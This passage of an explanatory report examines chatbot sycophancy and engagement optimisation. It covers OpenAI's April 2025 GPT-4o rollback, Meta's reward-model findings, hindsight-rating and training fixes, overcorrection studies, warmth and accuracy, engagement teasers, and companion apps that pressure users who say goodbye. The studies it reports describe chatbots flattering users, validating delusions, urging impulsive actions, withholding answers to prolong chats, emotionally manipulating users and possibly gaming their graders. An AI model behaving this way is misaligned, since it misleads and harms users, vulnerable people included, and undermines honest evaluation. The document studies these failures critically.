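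The researchers give no figures for the four biases and don't report an A/B test of a chatbot trained directly on these signals. Their account is the judgment of experienced engineers, but it comes from a company that would have had a strong commercial reason to use the signals if they had worked.

Cleaning up the reward model may not be enough. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier turns in the conversation. They now clean the training conversations as well.

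### What Meta did not measure

Nie and colleagues report no metric of whether users understood anything better or came away with true beliefs. The closest are standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which test the model rather than its users. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 83.2% for version 8 and 84.5% for version 14, so training for engagement did not erase much of its knowledge. But a chatbot that would answer a test question correctly can still agree with a user who has the same fact wrong, and none of the reported metrics would detect that.

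Some of the other measures could improve as honesty declined. Meta counted less preachy replies and a more positive tone as progress, and the share of positive replies rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8. Most people would welcome fewer lectures, but a warning about a risky plan can also sound preachy, and the figures do not show how many deserved warnings were lost.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

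OpenAI did not intend its April 2025 update to make ChatGPT flatter people. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its second, longer account of the update, OpenAI writes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

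The candidate model generally scored well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not asked its experienced in-house testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Still, some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

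| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored use and feedback; concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable; changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
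| Friday 2 May | Published its second account |

The model had done more than pay compliments. OpenAI says that it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

In an earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but much less with a false belief that nobody corrects.

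OpenAI made more relevant promises in its second account. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a release, and it committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates, because it had said little about this one when releasing it.

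### The argument over return rates

Seven months later, a New York Times investigation added detail about the decision, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B tests preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

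Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected. One member told the reporters that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described a less specific warning, saying that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review, but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew.

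Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI's hiring of a firm to track usage in early 2023 had been controversial because researchers questioned why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokesperson defended tracking this share, saying that people return to a chatbot that is useful to them. That is often true, but the measure doesn't distinguish those people from users who return for the praise.

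OpenAI also picked the version that people liked most out of several, which is best-of-N sampling applied to whole chatbots. If the candidates differed in flattery and nobody tested for it, choosing by users' approval would tend to select the most flattering one. Users' approval thus influenced HH's training, its selection from the candidates and the decision to release it.

Findings about harm had less influence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after a study linked heavy use to worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers thought of suggesting breaks to users during very long sessions. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed. The idea made no progress for months.

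The pressure to raise usage continued after the rollback. In October 2025, after users complained that the safer GPT-5 felt cold, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What the GPT-4o case cannot establish

The update is the best-known example of user feedback making a chatbot sycophantic. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show whether it is correct. The company called it an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

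To isolate the cause, OpenAI could have retrained the model without the thumbs reward, and again without the memory changes, and measured sycophancy each time. Neither of its accounts reports such an experiment, the weight of the new reward, or sycophancy scores for the versions before and after. On memory, OpenAI says only that it made sycophancy worse in some cases and that there is no evidence of a broad effect.

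Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the usual explanation, but it is the company's own conclusion, reported without the underlying data.

The thumbs reward added in April also can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. These included GG, the late March version that OpenAI went back to. Either something else had already made GPT-4o flatter people, or earlier training had used their ratings in another way. OpenAI's first account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping its models but doesn't explain how OpenAI used them before April.

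The case provides little evidence of how much the update misled people. OpenAI published no measurements of what users believed. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but other versions must account for much of that harm, because HH was available for only about five days and many of these conversations took place over the spring and summer.

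The A/B test may have been accurate about what it measured, and most people may have gone on liking HH after the release. Complaints came from the most vocal users, who shared absurd examples, such as the chatbot telling someone that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI has not said that average ratings or return rates fell.

### Do sycophancy tests now block releases?

OpenAI has since done much of what it promised. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a published safety report on the model, gives scores on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.040 for its reasoning model.

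A good score on such a test is less convincing if the model was trained to raise the same kind of score, because it may have learned to satisfy the grader. The system card does not describe a separate grader for the final test. But OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of real replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The April test had not measured sycophancy.

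The system card sets no score at which OpenAI would have refused to release GPT-5. Later cards describe the release process in more detail, though mostly for related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and for conversations with people showing signs of delusion or mania. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) confirms that these tests became part of the pre-release safety review.

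OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in offline tests. It also appeared to do worse in live tests, but there were too few cases to be sure. OpenAI said it was investigating. The model still did better than the August version, so the company could argue that the longer trend was good.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a similar decision. The model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in offline tests, including simulated long conversations. OpenAI did not observe an increase in undesirable responses in its live experiments, and it released the model while promising to investigate the mismatch. The card does not give the smallest increase those experiments could have detected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports another apparent decline in performance, this time on emotional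 reliance, that was too small to distinguish from chance. It again reports no increase in undesirable responses in live tests.

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant do not include a sycophancy score in their safety results, though the company may run the test without publishing it. OpenAI does have tests that can stop a model at another stage. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new "blocking" alignment tests that come before a model's wider use inside the company. OpenAI introduced them because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities and its capacity to act on its own.

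There is good evidence that OpenAI now measures sycophancy and trains against it, but there is no public example of a sycophancy test stopping a release. This is only weak evidence that the tests don't block releases, because a company has little reason to announce a version it never launched. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the sycophancy limit a new version must meet before release.

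### Which measures should be able to overrule a good A/B test

An A/B test that measures how much people like and use a new version gives better grounds for rejecting it than for releasing it. People who dislike or abandon the version have usually noticed something wrong with it, but the company can't use their approval to rule out errors they missed. A poor result on any measure of those errors should be enough to block the release, even if thumbs-up ratings or return visits increase.

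The two cases suggest these rules:

| Measure | When it should block a release | What should lift the block |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to users who state a false belief | The new version endorses the belief more often, beyond a limit set in advance | A retrained version stays within the limit on fresh prompts |
| Wrong answers that people accept as correct | The false positive rate rises on questions both versions got wrong | A larger test, with the usual time and materials, rules out a meaningful rise |
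| Long conversations with people who are distressed or easily led | Any one group gets clearly worse results, even if the average does not | A live sample large enough to rule out an increase of the size that matters |
| Concerns from expert testers | Several testers independently describe the same problem | A blind comparison designed to find that problem does not find it |
| Reward-model scores | The scores are unusually high, or differ sharply between sets of prompts | People who don't know which version wrote each reply confirm the improvement |

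As in the audit of a reward model, the test prompts should also include users who are right.

A limit on false answers is only useful if the test is large enough to show whether a new version exceeds it. Suppose the current chatbot endorses a user's false belief in 12% of test prompts, and the company will accept an increase of at most 2 percentage points. A new version does so in 19% of 1,000 prompts. The increase is 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 10. The whole range is above the limit, so the company blocks the release even though 3% more users returned in the A/B test.

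Suppose the team retrains the candidate and it also scores exactly 12% on 1,000 prompts. The range for the difference would be about −3 to +3 points, which doesn't rule out an increase of more than 2 points. Ruling that out would take about 2,000 prompts per version, treating the two sets of answers as independent. If the team uses 3,000 fresh prompts and measures a rate of 11%, the range is −2.6 to +0.6 points, and the company can lift the block.

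The same reasoning applies when a reassuring live test contradicts a worrying offline one. Offline tests concentrate on difficult conversations, so a worse result there may hardly matter in ordinary use, and a live test is a sensible way to check. But finding no increase in a live test is reassuring only if the test could have detected one. On Claude.ai, severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a company would have to grade about 31,000 conversations from each version. To detect a 25% increase, it would need about 370,000 from each. Several conversations from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people, so the real requirement is higher.

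Testers' concerns are harder to weigh. The testers were right about HH, but OpenAI has not said how often they have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they object to half of all updates, one correct objection means little. A company can measure how often its testers are right by having them write down their concerns before they see the A/B results, then recording how each update turns out.

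A vague concern can justify delaying a release until the concern can be tested. If testers say that a model validates people too eagerly, the developer can write a few hundred prompts about doubtful plans, have the old and new versions answer them, and ask judges to compare the answers without knowing which version wrote each one. This takes days, and a delay of a few days in April 2025 would have harmed OpenAI much less than the rollback did.

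Each test that can veto a release makes it more likely that a harmless version will be blocked. If a company runs ten independent tests with vetoes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will block about 40% of harmless versions. Requiring a test to fail again on fresh prompts before it blocks a release cuts that to about 2.5%. But this also makes real problems easier to miss, because a test that catches a problem 80% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 64% of the time. It is better to give only a few tests a veto, and to follow each alarm with a larger test rather than another of the same size.

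Some problems will get through anyway, so the release should be easy to reverse. OpenAI gave HH to everyone within two days. If it had expanded the release more slowly, fewer people would have used HH by the time the complaints arrived. A company can also keep a small random group on the old version for several months after the launch to see whether a gain in the first week lasts.

A company should also test the version it plans to fall back on. OpenAI replaced a sycophantic chatbot with GG, which was also sycophantic, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

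## Changing the feedback so that it rewards understanding

A release test can stop one misleading chatbot, but unless the developer changes the feedback, the next version will learn from it too. A developer can ask users for their ratings later, or ask them about something other than whether they liked the answer. Where better feedback is hard to get, the developer can train the chatbot on situations in which it tends to flatter people, or instruct it not to flatter them. Warning users is a poor substitute. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that labels disclosing a model's sycophancy change what people think of the system but don't reliably reduce its influence on them.

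### Rating an answer after seeing what came of it

Someone who rates a recommendation right away is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by showing raters an outcome before they judged.

The researchers trained a shopping chatbot on simulated customers. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three products met it. The customer then bought a product or left with nothing. A second model, called the world model, simulated the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacked 8K resolution. The customer compared two such shopping trips and picked the better one only after learning how each had turned out. The world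 model's input did not include the sales conversation, so the chatbot could not improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more attractively.

The researchers scored how well each customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

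After Llama 2 7B was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers' satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their purchases averaged −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised the average purchase score to +0.18. The average was still +0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately.

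The researchers then had 200 people in the United States shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person rated the chatbot, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
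|---|---|---|
| Rating straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for anyone who relies on thumbs-up ratings. The difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, so people could not tell the misleading assistant from the better one until they saw what they had bought.

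Real people took part only in the test, and their purchases were imaginary. The training depended on simulated customers. Liang and colleagues checked these against human judgments in ten shopping scenarios, and each time the simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true match rate as low as about 74%.

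The method also failed in a case where a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on later ratings said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain, because the simulated outcome covered only the product bought. Revealing the facts about all three products would have exposed the error, but real shoppers rarely get that information.

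Shopping suits this method because the world model had a table of every product's features. For the coffee plan, it would have to predict whether customers will keep their subscriptions without such data. If the simulation also wrongly let home sellers operate without a food licence, a chatbot that said they didn't need one would be rewarded for false advice, even though it had no incentive to distort the simulation.

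A simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error shrinks exponentially as raters see more of the future. If each month matters 10% less than the month before, a rater who sees the first twelve months still misses up to 28% (0.9^12) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice.

### How later ratings can reverse a ranking

Suppose users ask a chatbot about local business rules, and it can give a confident false answer or a candid one that admits what it doesn't know. These invented figures show how many users approve:

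| Answer | Approval at once | Approval after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and false | 80% | 40% |
| Candid | 55% | 65% |

The false answer leads by 25 points in approval at first and trails by 25 points later. Suppose the developer uses these approval rates as rewards, the starting model gives the false answer 20% of the time, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1. According to the formula for how training amplifies a preference, training on immediate approval would raise the false answer's share to about 75%, while training on later approval would lower it to about 2%.

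Few users answer follow-up questions. If 1,000 users rate each answer immediately and 5% of them rate it again later, pooling the ratings gives the false answer 78% approval and the candid one 55%, because there are too few later ratings to change the result much. The candid answer would come out ahead only if each later rating counted more than 20 times as much as an immediate one, and then a few dozen people would largely determine the reward.

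Those few dozen may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 6% of users respond to the follow-up, but only 2% of those let down by the false answer do, because the rest have stopped using the product. Among those who respond, 67% now approve of the false answer and 65% of the candid one, so the false answer is ahead again. The developer should therefore invite a random sample, record who didn't reply, and try to reach some of them another way.

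Even a perfect response rate would not help with users who never notice that they hold a false belief.

### Asking about understanding, regret and well-being

A developer can find some unnoticed errors by asking users a different question. The most direct option is to check what they understood. After the reply about turning a daily ritual into a relationship, the app could ask the shop owner what she plans to do on Monday. If she can't answer, the reply has probably failed, even if she enjoyed it, and the developer finds out the same day.

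The check must compare the user's answer with the facts, not just with the chatbot's reply. The woman selling coffee could accurately repeat the chatbot's claim that she needs no food licence and still be wrong. The questions should also vary, because a chatbot that could predict them might drill users on one point and neglect the rest. Such checks work best when experts agree on the answer. For an open question, the developer could ask the user to name the plan's biggest risk and have someone who knows the business judge the response. Liang and colleagues measured purchases and regret, not comprehension, so their results don't show how well training on such checks would work.

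Regret is easier to ask about, but it depends on luck and on what people find out. Someone may follow good advice and regret it because a supplier went bankrupt. People who bought nothing in the shopping study received no further information, so they could not discover that they had passed up a suitable product. A chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would cause no returns. Similarly, if a chatbot discourages a woman from opening a shop, she may never find out whether it would have succeeded. A developer who rewarded only low regret could end up with an overly cautious chatbot.

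Anderson and colleagues propose that companies follow up with users who opt in, days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use these users' answers to evaluate the chatbot, and would train on them only once researchers had shown that they measure what they should. For whole studies, Anderson and colleagues suggest questions about the particular decision, along with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing. They have not tested this proposal.

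General questionnaires are probably not sensitive enough to judge single replies, because one conversation rarely changes how satisfied someone is with life. A company would need about 6,300 responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.05 between two versions of a chatbot. With a 5% response rate, it would need to invite about 125,000 users per version.

Anderson and colleagues use an example to show why it is hard to trace an outcome to one reply. Someone repeatedly asks a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay the person from looking honestly at the relationship, though no single reply clearly caused the delay.

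They suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or keeping comfort separate from agreement. The second uses a model that forecasts how the conversation will turn out. If a reply lowers the forecast chance of a good outcome from 50% to 40%, it loses 10 points immediately, and if the next reply raises it to 70%, that reply gains 30. If the scoring is set up correctly, these interim points cancel out by the end, so the real outcome still decides which conversation was best. But if most users never report an outcome, the developer must rely on the forecast alone, and the chatbot can learn to exploit its mistakes, as it can with any reward model. The third compares whole conversations by what users reported afterwards.

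Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be noisy and intrusive, and that a company promoting "well-being" may impose its own values on people. They answer that companies should collect little data, state their goals and let users override the chatbot. They also argue that engagement metrics already affect people's lives in the long run, and that no one checks how. That is a good reason to measure outcomes, but the measurements may still be too inaccurate to train on.

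### Training on conversations that went wrong

Anthropic took a more targeted approach that did not require waiting for outcomes. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used software to pick out about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The company focused on relationships because conversations about them were much more common, so that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total.

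Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% on other topics. This can explain only a small part of the sycophancy in relationship advice. If the 18% and 9% rates applied to every topic, the extra pushback would add about half a percentage point of sycophancy, but relationships were 16 points above the overall rate. Hearing only one side of a quarrel may matter more. Anthropic found cases where Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong when it had only the user's account.

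The company collected ways that people had drawn out sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude produced two replies for each conversation. A separate copy of Claude then graded the replies on how well they followed Anthropic's written principles, so the grade did not depend directly on the user's approval.

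Anthropic tested two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. It chose conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, then had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This makes the test harder, because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved on other topics, although the artificial conversations were all about relationships.

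In one case, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation, so it neither gave in nor simply repeated the first answer.

The improvement is encouraging, but Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of it came from the new training, because many other things changed between models. The test could also exaggerate the gain because it used conversations in which older models had failed. A new model with different weaknesses would probably do better on those conversations even if it was just as sycophantic overall. Anthropic did not report how often the new models contradicted users who were right, or what happened to people who followed their advice.

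### Instructing the chatbot not to agree

Adding an instruction is the easiest fix because it needs no new feedback or training. In October 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech reported a simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced the validation of delusions by 73.8%. That could mean a fall from 80% of replies to 21%, or from 8% to 2%.

*The Silicon Mirror* (2026) reports both rates for a similar instruction. On 437 questions designed to draw out false answers, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to be truthful reduced sycophancy from 9.6% to 2.1%, or from about 42 replies to 9. The paper defined sycophancy broadly, including replies that corrected the user but opened with so much affirmation that someone seeking confirmation would feel validated, so some of the reduction may have been a change in tone.

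An instruction can also have almost no effect. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3 4B, not to change its answer without a reason. When a user then questioned its correct answers, it abandoned 7.3% of them, compared with 7.9% without the instruction.

An instruction to be honest can lose its effect in a long conversation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) simulated users with delusional ideas and, at the fourth turn, told the model to be honest. The model pushed back, but returned to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the theme. It still criticised the same claims correctly when it saw them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that the model's own earlier replies outweighed the instruction, but has not tested this. If that is the reason, a developer might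 do better to have another copy of the model review the user's claims without the preceding chat. The samples were small, and most of the experiments used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

### How close these tests come to real use

| Repair | Who or what gave the feedback | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after a simulated outcome | Simulated customers | 200 people making imaginary purchases |
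| Delayed follow-ups and well-being scales | Nobody yet | Not tested as a reward |
| Training on pushback about relationships | A copy of Claude | Real past conversations, continued by new models |
| Instructions | No feedback needed | Fixed questions and simulated users |

None of these tests followed live users to see what they believed after using the repaired chatbot. Results can also depend on the software researchers use to reach a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface with the programming interface that researchers use for automated tests, and found very different results across 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A developer who has tested an instruction only through the programming interface should therefore repeat the test in the app before relying on it.

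### When correction goes too far

The easiest way to stop a chatbot from giving in to users is to stop it from ever changing its answer. It would do very well on a test of sycophancy but be useless to a user who had found a real mistake. Researchers have measured this overcorrection and found that it can be severe.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence. They then tested whether the models would still correct their wrong answers after seeing a reference note. In one fact-checking test, the training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unsupported changes by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced justified corrections by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the user presented the note as their own view.

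That was one of the worst cases. Across four models and four sets of questions, the training reduced unsupported changes in 12 of 16 combinations, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence. The training made Qwen3 8B, which had rarely given in before, give in more often on all four sets.

Training on both skills together worked better. On the same fact-checking test, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsupported changes was 26.4 points lower, and it made no fewer justified changes. But Ma and colleagues found that the combined training failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations.

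Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models a claim that conflicted with the model's own answer, attributing it either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Half the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus 5 would look far better on a standard sycophancy test. But Opus 5 adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy tended to lower both rates, even though they mentioned only the user.

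Shapira and colleagues think this happens partly because giving in to users is a side effect of a useful ability to revise answers when new information arrives. The models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer, which supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, removing every reward for pleasing people would still leave some sycophancy, at least on factual questions. A developer would also have to teach the model how much weight to give different kinds of evidence.

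The design of the test affects how bad the problem looks. Lee asked small models multiple-choice questions, objected to each answer without giving a reason, and limited the length of the reply. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. A developer who used the short limit would conclude that the model gains almost nothing from reconsidering its answers, and might train it to stop doing so.

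Lee also gives a simple formula for whether objections help overall:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the accuracy before the objection, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. For the longer replies, a was 66%, so accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 percentage points. A chatbot that is already right 95% of the time has more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct. Unexplained objections will make it more accurate only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

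These experiments measured stubbornness on questions with known answers. They provide little evidence about the other way to overcorrect, which is to find fault with a sound plan to seem independent. To test for that, a developer would need to give the chatbot plans that experienced people had judged to be good and count how often it invented an objection.

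## Weighing engagement against understanding in product design

Even with better feedback, a company has to decide how warm its chatbot should sound, whether replies should end with a question, and how the chatbot should respond when someone wants to leave. These choices can keep people talking, and they can also help or hinder understanding.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The participants valued being able to talk immediately, cheaply and without judgment, and several could not afford therapy. Many disliked how eagerly the chatbot agreed with them and how hard it was to end a conversation. The interviews show how people who depend on these chatbots experience their design, but not how common such reactions are. The participants were volunteers who may have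 been unusually reflective, and the researchers say they began with the view that current AI governance is inadequate.

### Warmth

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a friendlier manner makes a chatbot less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

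The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. The range in the paper's summary, 10 to 30 points, is higher than the average for plain questions. Four of the five models scored about as well as before on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, so a developer who ran only that test would probably have missed the problem.

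Fine-tuning a model in any style can damage it. To check for this, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used a larger set of conversations from the same source and added a version trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. That version got worse too. On questions about general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, the average scores of the warm and unchanged-tone versions differed by only about half a point across three model families. They attribute the declines mainly to a mismatch between the training conversations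 and the test questions.

The two teams tested different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues graded written replies. A warm model might pick the right option from a list but still soften the correction when writing to someone who is sad. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also could not show much further harm, because the models avoided sycophancy in only 4–6% of cases before any training.

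A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the original warning. They trained models on 4,803 examples, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to the task, such as direct for mathematics, firm for people seeking agreement and warm for emotional support. On a test of honesty under pressure, the models trained to be warm throughout scored 7 to 29 points lower than the others in all three model families. The others had been trained on firm replies, which may explain some of their advantage. Still, matching the tone to the task looks safer than using a warm tone for everything.

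Developers may be able to keep a chatbot's kindness and remove its false agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), researchers changed how much models praised users without changing how often the models agreed with users' errors. But users may not separate the two. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), replies that people judged more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic to them, though not more trustworthy. A developer who asks users only whether the chatbot was empathetic could therefore reward flattery. Personality settings carry a similar risk. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that nine of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters, although one showed a moderate opposite trend.

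### Questions at the end of a reply

Some closing questions help the chatbot give a better answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people used either an ordinary health chatbot or one that asked for missing details, such as whether a rash came with other symptoms. Users of the second often supplied those details and were less likely to change the subject or leave early. In such cases, engagement and understanding can rise together because a longer conversation gives the chatbot the facts it needs. Clear tutoring can work the same way. A student who follows one step can try the next, and her attempt shows the tutor what she has misunderstood.

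Conversation length alone is a poor sign of benefit, though. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a chatbot that helped people make progress on their goals. Among its 107 users, those who sent more messages set more specific goals (a correlation of 0.24) but made no more progress towards them (0.01). Longer sessions were not clearly associated with more progress either (0.09). A sample of this size could miss a weak relationship, but message counts would have been a poor measure of these users' progress.

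Other questions only prolong the conversation, a practice that *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) calls "interaction padding". One of Vecchione's participants told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it sent another reply saying it would stop. Another participant said that a chatbot's continued questions had made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist later resolved the issue.

In March 2026, ChatGPT users noticed replies that ended with a teaser. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a haircut that ended by mentioning a specific mistake stylists make, without saying what it was. A teaser like this hurts understanding more than an unnecessary question does, because the answer leaves out something useful so that the user will send another message.

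Some people suspected that reinforcement learning had taught the models to write teasers. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports 450 runs of a question known to draw teasers and 864 tests on more varied questions, all without a system prompt. None of the replies contained a teaser. On the ChatGPT website, the teasers seemed to appear in several models at once and to disappear from all of them around 17 March. The paper concludes that a change to the system prompt was the likely cause, though training might have made the behaviour easy to trigger. The evidence is indirect, but if this conclusion is right, cleaning up the training data would not have prevented the teasers.

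Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings also tends to make it ask too few clarifying questions, as Meta found, while rewarding it when users send more messages could make it ask too many.

### How a companion app answers a goodbye

People often say goodbye to companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared set. Five of the apps answered with emotional pressure 37% of the time, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

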